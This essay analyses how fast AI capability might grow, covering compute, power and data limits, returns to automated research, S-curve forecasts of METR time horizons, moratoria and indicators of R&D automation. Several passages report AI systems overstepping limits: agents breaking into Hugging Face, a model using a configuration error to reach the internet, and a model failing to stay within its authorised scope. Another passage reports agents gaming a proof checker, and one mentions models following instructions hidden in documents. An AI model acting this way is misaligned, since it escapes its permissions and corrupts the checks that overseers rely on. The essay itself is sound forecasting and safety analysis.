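Under Ord's phases, a sharp fall in the growth rate would mean that little improvement was left. But if r declines gradually, the growth rate could start to fall with two-thirds of the doublings still to come, and capability could rise enormously during the taper.

The most specific parts of each account are the weakest. Ord gives good reasons to expect a minimum generation time but doesn't establish how long it is, and his machine-speed phase never happens if progress reaches the ceiling first. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities depend on r, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to Forethought's data post, algorithms might have improved only half as fast if the computing used for training had stayed constant. In that case r would be half the historical estimate, so any estimate below 2 would drop below 1, and progress would slow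 from the day AI took over the research, however distant the limits were.

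## What could slow or stop progress, and how near are those limits?

An intelligence explosion would end at some limit, and Davidson and Houlden had to guess how far away it is. Other limits are much closer. The supply of money, electricity and chips can't keep growing at its present pace for long. Today's kinds of chip, model and training may each have limits that new kinds would overcome. Physics also sets permanent limits, and people can decide to slow down. Genewein and colleagues list seven such frictions and leave open whether any of them would stop progress for years or only slow it.

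### Money, electricity and chips

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows through better algorithms (3x a year), higher spending on hardware (2.5x) and cheaper computing (1.5x). Measured in doublings, algorithms supply about 45% of that growth, spending 38% and cheaper computing 17%. Spending looks the hardest to sustain.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from $40 billion a year to about $2.6 trillion, or roughly 2% of the world economy. The companies that build most of the data centres are also running short of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined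 capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need money from lenders or investors who believe the revenue will come.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A lack of money could therefore slow progress before a takeoff, but AI that could do most paid mental work would earn enough to ease that limit considerably.

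Electricity supply and construction are harder to speed up. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest single training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average. If AI used 30 gigawatts now and its use doubled every year, it would need all the world's current electricity output in about seven years.

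Long before then, developers may have to wait for data centres and chip factories to be built. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre, planned at over 1.5 gigawatts, though a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, was due to take only two. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory is also scarce, and the price of one common type rose from $110 in May 2025 to $415 that December.

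Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed once. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

The leading companies can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their computing grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to 100% in about three years. But they would have to slow down sooner, because other customers want chips too. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* makes the similar point that part of the past growth came from switching existing chip capacity to AI, which companies can do only once.

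Longer training runs are another source of compute growth that is running out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, partly because runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. At that rate, a three-month run would become a one-year run in about four years, and Epoch AI thinks much longer runs are unlikely, at least for now. Without the lengthening, compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold.

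Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that investment, computing, data, hardware and energy can all probably stay on trend until 2030, barring a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or power. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* places the slowdown slightly earlier. It calculates that the raw computing power of a leading training system rises about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.

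AI may design better chips and data centres, but it can't yet build them. Construction could slow progress before a takeoff and would slow it during a fast one. If a takeoff lasted ten months, a factory upgrade begun on the first day would finish more than a year after the takeoff ended.

### What if computing power grows more slowly?

The effect depends on whether algorithms keep improving when computing power stops growing. The table starts from Genewein and colleagues' three factors and varies only the growth in spending. The middle columns assume algorithmic progress stays at threefold a year, while the last two assume it slows in proportion to computing power.

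| Spending on hardware | Effective compute, algorithms hold | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Effective compute, algorithms slow too | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5x a year | 11.3x a year | 2.9 | 11.3x a year | 2.9 |
| Grows 1.5x a year | 6.8x a year | 3.6 | 4.4x a year | 4.7 |
| Stays flat | 4.5x a year | 4.6 | 2.1x a year | 9.3 |

If spending stopped rising but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, AI progress would slow by a little over a third. Cunningham and colleagues found a gain of 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per doubling. At that rate, the yearly gain would drop from about 16 points to about 10, or to about 5 if algorithmic progress also slowed.

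The last two columns follow Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use the economists' growth equation, but replace researchers with the computing power spent on experiments. If that computing power grows steadily at a rate g, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at (λ/β)g, where λ and β are the exponents for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find. They then assume that time horizons depend on effective training compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of all research computing, the result is

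growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)g

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons, and a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its old pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

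Their evidence supports only half of the model. They compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, with some levelling off at the top. This tests whether γ is constant, but not whether algorithmic progress depends on computing power. The historical record can't settle the second question either, because algorithmic progress and computing power have both grown so steadily that there is no slow period to compare with a fast one.

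The model also assumes that researchers are never the constraint, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. It is a reasonable guide to a slowdown before AI takes over research. After that, its forecast is only as reliable as the argument that a shortage of chips would cancel out the extra research labour from AI.

### Data and experiments

Language models learn from text that people wrote over centuries, and another year of books and papers adds little to it. Models are growing faster than the supply of new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that useful text will run out within this decade. Simply training models on their own output can make them worse.

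A developer can make better use of that output by using extra computing power to search for good answers, keeping the best ones, and training the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go this way, without studying human games. AI can therefore largely remove the data limit by itself in games, mathematics and programming, where there is a way to check which answers are good. In other areas, a shortage of data could slow progress both before and during a takeoff.

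The time that experiments take matters more as research labour becomes cheaper. Even with infinitely fast thinking, a project that spends half its time waiting for results can only double its speed, and one that spends a tenth of its time waiting can speed up at most tenfold. AI might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it can't make a chemical reaction run faster or a patient respond sooner to a drug. This limit would matter mainly during a takeoff, and more in chipmaking and biology than in software.

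Genewein and colleagues are less worried about a shortage of researchers. The chip industry increased its number of researchers 18-fold. If AI could do the work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would provide the same increase in about 15 months, at no extra cost. This would supply more thinking, but the extra researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

### The limits of today's methods

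A plateau in current methods would end progress only if nothing replaced them. Today's AI uses silicon chips, neural networks, and training that relies on checkable answers, each of which could have its own limit.

Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. In large systems, chips also increasingly sit idle while data travels from memory or other chips, so adding more brings diminishing returns. AI could help invent a replacement for silicon, but companies would still need years to build the factories, and a software intelligence explosion could begin and end on the old chips before then.

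Neural networks could turn out to be the wrong kind of program for some abilities. Genewein and colleagues mention models that invent facts, or that follow instructions hidden in a document they were only supposed to read. Each new generation of models has reduced these faults, which suggests developers can fix them gradually. But if the faults come from training on huge collections of existing text, developers might have to train models in a different way.

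Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, proposes a deeper problem called the abstraction barrier. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use now, but containing only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. Today's models learn such concepts from people, who developed them over centuries by testing ideas against the world. If AI can't form new ones, each system might stop near human level, though many systems working together could still achieve far more than people can.

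I find this argument suggestive but not strong. No single person in 1650 would have arrived at general relativity either. The theory took generations of people and instruments, so the fair comparison is with a large group of AI systems that can run experiments for a long time, which nobody has tried.

The need for checkable answers is a more immediate problem. Recent models improved quickly at mathematics and coding because they could attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that passed a check. Ord contrasts this with running a café, where an AI learning the same way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it could run a profitable one. He argues that even unlimited effective compute might not produce skill in fields without a reliable way to score results. If AI stayed mediocre at judging which research is worth doing, a takeoff could stall soon after it began.

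Checks can also fail when a system learns to pass them without doing the intended work. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating. If self-improving AI learned from scores like these, its scores would rise without any improvement in its abilities.

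AI can write new tests and watch for cheating, so it may partly remove this limit too. But developers need tests they can still trust when no person can judge the answers, and nobody knows how to make such tests for general intelligence. The problem would get worse during a takeoff, when developers would rely on those tests most.

### How much room is left?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how far AI could improve within about a decade. In their moderate scenario, the largest training runs use 10,000 times as much computing power before electricity and other constraints stop the growth, and algorithms become 1,000 times as efficient. Together, these gains raise effective training compute ten-millionfold, an average of fivefold a year, which is about half the recent pace. The computing power available for running models also rises 10,000-fold.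 They multiply these two increases to get a hundred-billionfold increase in the total research effort AI can supply.

MacAskill and Moorhouse derive their figure for algorithms from their figure for computing power. They assume that the two keep growing in the same proportion as in recent years, when training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold. Each tenfold increase in computing power then comes with a 5.4-fold improvement in algorithms, so four tenfold increases come with an 835-fold improvement, which they round up. If they had assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year for ten years regardless of computing power, they would have got 59,000-fold. Their moderate scenario therefore resembles the pessimistic columns of the table.

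The 10,000-fold increase rests partly on a 2024 study in which Epoch AI judged that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Electricity would be the first constraint and chip production the second. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a run of the projected size would be about 400 times larger. If training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would reach that size by about 2029, less than four years after Grok 4.

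In MacAskill and Moorhouse's rapid scenario, AI improves its own software, which increases effective training compute by roughly another factor of a million. They give about even odds that such a feedback loop would accelerate progress. They argue that there is this much room for improvement by comparing AI with the human brain. One estimate they cite puts a person's learning up to adulthood at the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations, whereas they expect a model they call GPT-6 to need about 10²⁹. If that model were as capable as a person, it would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently. They expect the limit on efficiency to be well above the brain's level, because the brain can't copy what one part has learned directly into another and sees about 10,000 times less data than would be ideal for its size.

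The comparison shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers could find it quickly. A baby's brain already has structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and the 10²⁴ figure leaves that out. The gap also depends on how much training computation AI needs to reach human level. If 10²⁷ operations were enough, the gap would be a thousandfold, or ten doublings instead of about 17.

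MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the loop could hit diminishing returns before it reached any absolute ceiling. If it were equally likely to stop anywhere along those 17 doublings, it would complete about eight on average. Software would then become roughly 300 times as efficient, which is far less than a millionfold gain but would still be dramatic if it happened within a year. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, the same progress would take about two and a half years.

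### What physics allows

Physical limits are so distant that they would matter only after a takeoff. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times as much, but each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, chips could become about 200,000 times as energy-efficient before reaching the limit. That would take 30 years if efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle become even more efficient.

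Energy leaves even more room for growth. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 6 million times the 30 gigawatts assumed earlier for AI. Chips near Landauer's limit, running on all of that sunlight, could do about a trillion times as much computing as AI does now. The Sun's total output is about 2 billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Ord notes that our galaxy has some 200 billion stars, but growth beyond the solar system would be slow, and its percentage rate would keep falling.

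AI can't remove these limits, and some problems would be too hard for it even with all that energy. If adding one item to a problem doubles the number of combinations to search, a computer a billion times as powerful could handle only about 30 more items. Forecasting a chaotic system is similarly hard. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

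A limit on perfect answers tells us very little about how good imperfect ones can get. Genewein and colleagues observe that no computer could search every possible game of chess, so a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess. But programs that approximate perfect play already beat every human player.

### Why an explosion could stall far below those limits

By definition, a software intelligence explosion happens on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It would end, at the latest, when AI had found the best software for those chips. Even then, almost all of the possible trillionfold increase in computing power would remain.

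The slowdown could well come earlier. AI that is good at making many small improvements might perfect neural networks without inventing what should replace them. Ord doubts that today's systems can produce the rare ideas that start new approaches. The AI that starts an intelligence explosion could also pass its weaknesses on to its successors.

Progress would then slow without stopping. Suppose software improved 300-fold in one year and then reached its ceiling, while chips and spending kept multiplying effective compute by 3.75 a year. Growth in effective compute would fall from about eight doublings a year to about two. But the absolute yearly gain would still rise, from 299 times the starting level in the first year to 825 times in the next, so people using the systems might not notice the slowdown for some time. A new kind of algorithm could later set off another burst of growth.

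### Slowing down on purpose

People could slow AI progress before, during or after a takeoff, regardless of where the technical limits are. OpenAI, for example, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because one of them had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026).

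OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon followed, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests of it from 17 November.

Pauses this short barely change the trajectory. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that pauses for two weeks ends up with about 8% less than it would have had, and reaches each later milestone two weeks late. Its growth then continues at the same rate as before, though its rivals may not have paused.

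*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Coordination on pace is the part that would slow AI, but it needs agreement from everyone else. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary and deals with internal controls and outside auditors. By early December, OpenAI's training pause had been over for two months.

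Ord would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, which would stay in place until society decided to lift it. He distinguishes this from a pause, after which development resumes automatically. He is unsure exactly what the moratorium should restrict, and his options would have quite different effects. A cap on capability would limit how capable AI could become. A speed limit on annual gains would let capability keep rising, but in roughly a straight line, so its growth rate would fall. Limiting the computing power that AI may use for AI research would weaken the feedback loop and might prevent a sharp rise in the growth rate.

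A moratorium could also make a later takeoff faster, because chips could accumulate in the meantime. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times as large after a two-year ban. Ord suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that governments could coordinate so closely, since economic and military rivalry rewards whoever continues development. More capable AI would increase the reward for cheating and might help people hide it. Ord replies that most people who call verification impossible have hardly thought about it. When the United States and the Soviet Union had to prove to each other that they had destroyed bombers, someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could photograph them. Negotiators would need time to find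 a similar method for chips, and they are much more likely to have that time before a takeoff than during one that lasts a few months.

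## What observations would tell the trajectories apart?

Early on an S-curve, fitting several curves to past AI progress and seeing which fits best doesn't show whether progress is nearing a limit. This is the simplest test, and early on is when an answer would be most useful.

In the logistic equation, a ceiling K lowers AI's growth rate by the fraction A/K, where A is AI's current level. At 1% of the ceiling, AI grows 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. METR's time horizons can be wrong by a factor of two, which makes such a small slowdown hard to detect.

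The levels separate slowly too. Suppose uninterrupted exponential growth would have taken AI to a level E. An S-curve that started far below its ceiling has by then reached about

A = E / (1 + E/K)

which is half of E only when E equals K. At that moment the S-curve is at half its ceiling and its yearly gain is at its peak. An observer with one measurement and a twofold margin of error therefore can't see the bend before the midpoint.

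Random errors partly cancel out across many measurements, but the early slowdown in an S-curve is still hard to detect because it is so small. If the time horizon doubles every seven months when it is far below the ceiling, it still doubles every 7.8 months at 10% of the ceiling. Growing from 1% to 10% of the ceiling takes about two years, and reaching half the ceiling, where the doubling time is 14 months, takes almost two more. The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. Two S-curves that start at 1, with ceilings of a thousand and a million, are less than 1% apart when they reach 10.

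### The Wharton forecast

METR's researchers fitted an S-curve to their data and reported that its inflection point, where the yearly gain peaks, was far in the future. A University of Pennsylvania team, mostly from the Wharton School, later fitted S-curves to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so their fit implied that time horizons would never reach twice their level on that date.

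The S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes on these models, against about 18 for METR's exponential. That comparison favours the S-curve, which has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they chose the curve that minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Measuring errors in minutes made the fit depend mostly on the newest models. Overestimating a four-minute horizon by a factor of two adds 16 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a 150-minute horizon by a fifth adds 900. Over the short period those newest models span, a straight line, an exponential and the middle of an S-curve look much the same.

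The paper's second model offers a reason for the bend. It treats AI ability as the product of two parts, the base model and "reasoning", meaning the training, new in late 2024, that gets a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. Each part follows its own S-curve. The fit puts the midpoint of the base curve at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. In this model, reasoning kept the overall trend looking exponential after base models had begun to flatten, and progress would level off without another breakthrough.

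Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps rising steeply until the midpoint of the last curve, then flattens. Its growth rate falls earlier because fewer curves are still rising after each one flattens.

The next models did much better than the simple S-curve allowed. Claude Opus 4.5 came out a few days after the last model in the data, and METR puts its time horizon at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, reached about twelve hours. The curve implied that horizons would never double again, but they more than doubled in three months. Measurement error might explain part of that jump, but it could hardly also explain METR's May 2026 estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

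The exponential forecast was also too low. Starting from Opus 4.5 and doubling every seven months, it predicted a time horizon of about six hours in February and a little over eight in May, roughly half of what the new models achieved. These results are strong evidence against a ceiling at a few hours, but they don't confirm a steady growth rate.

The two-part model is harder to judge. It stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, so it was also too low in the spring. METR's plot can't test the model's distinctive prediction, a plateau after July. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the plot ended with Mythos in May.

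Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim that their own forecast was rigorous. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They were right about that, but their S-curve turned out to be even more fragile. They also identified the most important question, whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and accepted that curve-fitting can't answer it.

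### How long do trends last?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve), ranked the Wharton paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who saw an S-curve too early. Second place went to the *World Energy Outlook*, which forecast year after year that new solar installations would level off, while they kept growing. Third place went to the United Nations, which kept predicting that the decline in birth rates would soon slow. In many countries the decline continued at the same pace, though Alexander thinks South Korea's birth rate may at last have levelled off.

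He accepts that every exponential ends. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and gave way to the next. The record then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for another generation. But he sees no particular reason to expect a trend to bend just when someone is analysing it.

These examples show that experts can predict a flattening too early, but not how often they do. Alexander picked them because the forecasts failed, and one could easily list people who extrapolated a trend just before it broke, such as anyone who extrapolated the airspeed record just before it stopped rising.

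*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends forecasting from an understanding of the process wherever possible. An epidemiologist can predict when an epidemic will slow from how fast the disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. For a trend nobody understands, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Similarly, a visitor to a geyser should expect to wait minutes for the next eruption if the last one was ten minutes ago, but shouldn't wait at all if it was 100,000 years ago.

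In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age T ends within the next s years is

s / (T + s)

He dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and it has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. On the Wharton account, the trend to watch is training models to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and was 20 months old when Alexander wrote. The same formula gives that trend a 55% chance of ending within two years.

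The formula also assumes that the observer sees the trend at a random point between its start and end, but people start writing about AI when progress is most striking, which might well be near the peak.

Lindy's law suits things with no built-in expiry date, but AI's growth has several built-in limits. The formula gives the trend a 25% chance of lasting at least another 21 years. At one doubling every seven months, a twelve-hour time horizon would grow to more than 90 million years in that time, and spending on chips would reach its limits long before then. Alexander offers the rule only to people who reject detailed models of AI progress, so its poor fit is mainly a reason to use those models. Several of them, including Whitfill and colleagues' projection from OpenAI's spending plans, show growth slowing towards the end of the decade.

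He concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level must either produce a better model or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who says growth will continue. It also concerns the level AI reaches, not the pace of progress, so a taper that began far above human ability would not support the people he is arguing against.

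### The scale can create a slowdown

People could dispute the shape of AI progress even with a perfect record of it, because the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, as in Ord's chess example.

METR's scale may be distorted in this way. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and instead estimated this relationship from the systems' successes and failures. Their estimates predicted held-out results better. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

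Suppose AI ability, measured by the difficulty of the tasks it can do, rose by the same amount every year. Time horizons would rise quickly as AI passed through the easy stretch and then grow more slowly. An observer might see an acceleration and then a taper, even though ability had risen at a constant pace. Leading models crossed this stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so comparing growth in those years with growth before or after them requires particular care.

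Nguyen and Fithian dispute that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is always an equal step, though they don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their difficulty scale is also a choice, on which equal steps change the odds of success by equal factors.

### Measured returns don't settle the future

Another approach is to measure the returns to AI research and work out whether they are high enough for an explosion. One accurate measurement would be enough if the returns parameter r were the same at every level of capability, as the economists' equation assumes.

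Ord shows that without such an assumption, measurements over any finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Whether growth becomes singular depends on returns at every level the system will ever reach, and nobody can measure returns at levels it hasn't reached yet. Later returns could be strong enough to make up for weak ones now, or weak enough to prevent an explosion despite strong ones now.

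Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, growth will be faster than any exponential but will never reach infinity. The rate could also stay at 30%, which is ordinary exponential growth, or drop back to 10%. All these futures fit the three months of data equally well.

Small errors matter most near the threshold. Suppose λ = 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months, as in the earlier example of automated research. The third doubling then takes 3.7 months if r is 1.1 and 4.4 months if r is 0.9. After a year, the doubling times on the accelerating and fading paths differ by less than 20%, which is well within the error of any existing measure.

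An explosion is still more likely if measured returns are above the threshold than if they are below it. Ord suggests also watching how returns change as capability rises, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink.

### Indicators that follow the mechanism

Trajectories that look alike on a graph of capability can have different causes, some of them measurable. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Many concern human oversight of AI research, but several are directly relevant to the trajectory.

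Generation time is the best guide to whether the growth rate can keep rising. Ord wants leading companies to report it, especially for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and for the reinforcement learning that follows. The time between product launches is a poor substitute, because companies launch minor updates and hold back finished models.

The time between AI generations is most useful when considered alongside how much each generation improves. If generations still take a month but each one adds less than the last, AI may be approaching a ceiling. If each generation still doubles capability but takes three months instead of one, the likelier causes are a shortage of chips, slow experiments or longer safety testing, and the growth rate could recover.

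AI's share of the research shows how close the feedback loop is to running without people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose using software to track how researchers spend their time, since a shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. They also suggest tracking the number of research staff, the amount of computing used to run AI inside the company, and computing's share of research spending. Each of these measures can be misleading. For example, staff numbers could fall because a company is short of money, and computing costs could rise because chips have become more expensive.

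Experiments could provide better evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose comparing how people alone, AI alone, and the two together perform on the same research tasks. As long as the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing. If AI alone did just as well on a wide range of tasks, full automation would be near.

A graph of AI's share of research work can falsely suggest that progress is tapering off, because the share can't go above 100% and its curve must flatten even during runaway growth. The last few percentage points also matter far more than they appear to. Work that people still do at their old speed limits the pace of research, just as waiting for experiments does. If people do 10% of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, and if they do 1%, at most a hundredfold. The rise in AI's share from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the limit by ten, as does the whole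 rise from zero to 90%.

Once AI does the research, accelerating and fading progress differ in how much progress each unit of research effort yields. To estimate that yield, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this breakdown.

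A falling r would in principle give early warning of a taper. In the earlier example, where r declines evenly from 1.5 to zero, r would fall to about 1.27 after five doublings of software efficiency, six doublings before the growth rate peaked. Nobody could detect a change that small today, because the ranges around published estimates of r are far wider.

Measuring progress with computing power held fixed is the direct test for a software intelligence explosion. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measuring how much the computing power needed to reach a given score falls each year. A large and sustained rise in these efficiency gains would suggest that automated research was working.

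This measure shows how much computing AI needs to reach an old level of performance, but not whether the best performance is still rising. The computing needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the top score stayed at 75%. Some gains that look like better software also come partly from more computing. In one cited comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that only moved to larger runs would appear to have improved its software about fourfold.

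The clearest evidence would come from a period in which computing power stopped growing but research continued, as might happen in an investment slump. If software kept improving at the same pace, fears of a chip bottleneck would look exaggerated.

Input growth is the easiest of these for outsiders to track, because some figures on chips, electricity, spending and staff are public. Tracking it helps explain a slowdown after it appears. If growth in computing power halves and growth in time horizons then halves too, that matches the prediction of Whitfill and colleagues' model and is not evidence about whether intelligence has a ceiling. Diminishing returns or a limit of current methods become much more likely if progress slows while inputs keep growing at the same rate.

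Much of the most useful information is commercially sensitive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Even then, people would have to agree on what counts as a warning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the proposed metrics don't specify the level at which automation becomes excessive, and that the companies already publishing such figures haven't set one either.

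### What each trajectory predicts

The table applies the indicators to the main capability trajectories. Bostrom's argument implies the "rise, peak and taper" path, which Ord describes in phases. The column for r covers research by both people and AI.

| Trajectory | Generation time | AI's share of research | Returns parameter r | Progress with computing power fixed | Input growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
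| Plateau under present methods | Steady or longer | Stalls well short of 100% | Falls towards zero | Slows almost to a stop | Continues at first, then drops as investors lose confidence |
| Series of S-curves | Varies with the method | Rises in steps | Falls, then jumps when a new method arrives | Comes in bursts | Continues through the slow periods |
| Continued exponential growth | Roughly steady | Rises gradually | Steady | Modest, because much of the growth depends on more computing | Steady percentage growth |
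| Speed-up that fades | Shortens, then levels off | Nears 100% | Below 1 by the time AI does the research | Jumps, then each doubling takes longer | Can be flat during the jump |
| Runaway growth | Keeps shortening | Nears 100% | Stays above 1 | Each doubling is faster than the last | Can be flat |
| Rise, peak and taper | Shortens to a minimum | Nears 100% | Starts above 1 and later falls below it | Speeds up, then slows | Can be flat until late in the taper |

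The trajectories in the last two rows are identical until the generation time stops shrinking or r starts to fall. Since runaway growth must also end eventually, they differ mainly in how long the acceleration lasts. The fading path diverges from both earlier, because its doubling times start to lengthen soon after AI takes over the research.

A plateau and a slow stretch between two S-curves are the hardest to tell apart. Continued investment might suggest that companies expect a new method, but they can be wrong.

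The table leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's slow adoption, Hanson's new growth mode and Vinding's many bottlenecks because these ideas are mainly about the economy. Testing them would require data on how firms use AI, how much the economy produces and how fast it can build power stations and factories.

### False signs of a taper

Benchmark scores flatten as AI approaches a perfect score, even if its ability keeps rising steadily. Suppose a model starts at 50% on a test and its ability then rises by the same amount each year, enough to multiply its odds of success by about 2.7. Its scores would be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the yearly gain would fall from 23 points to 3. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and METR's longest tasks take people only about 16 hours. Researchers can check for this effect by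 giving the same models a harder test. If the newer models still pull ahead on it, the old test caused the flattening.

Withholding models can make AI progress look slower to the public than it is. If the best public model is three months behind the best internal one at the start of a year and nine months behind at the end, the public sees only six months of progress that year. The apparent pace recovers once the lag stops growing, even if the lag never shrinks. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that release dates can depend on safety as well as capability. Outsiders can correct for this lag only if companies disclose what their unreleased models can do, including those they use for their own research.

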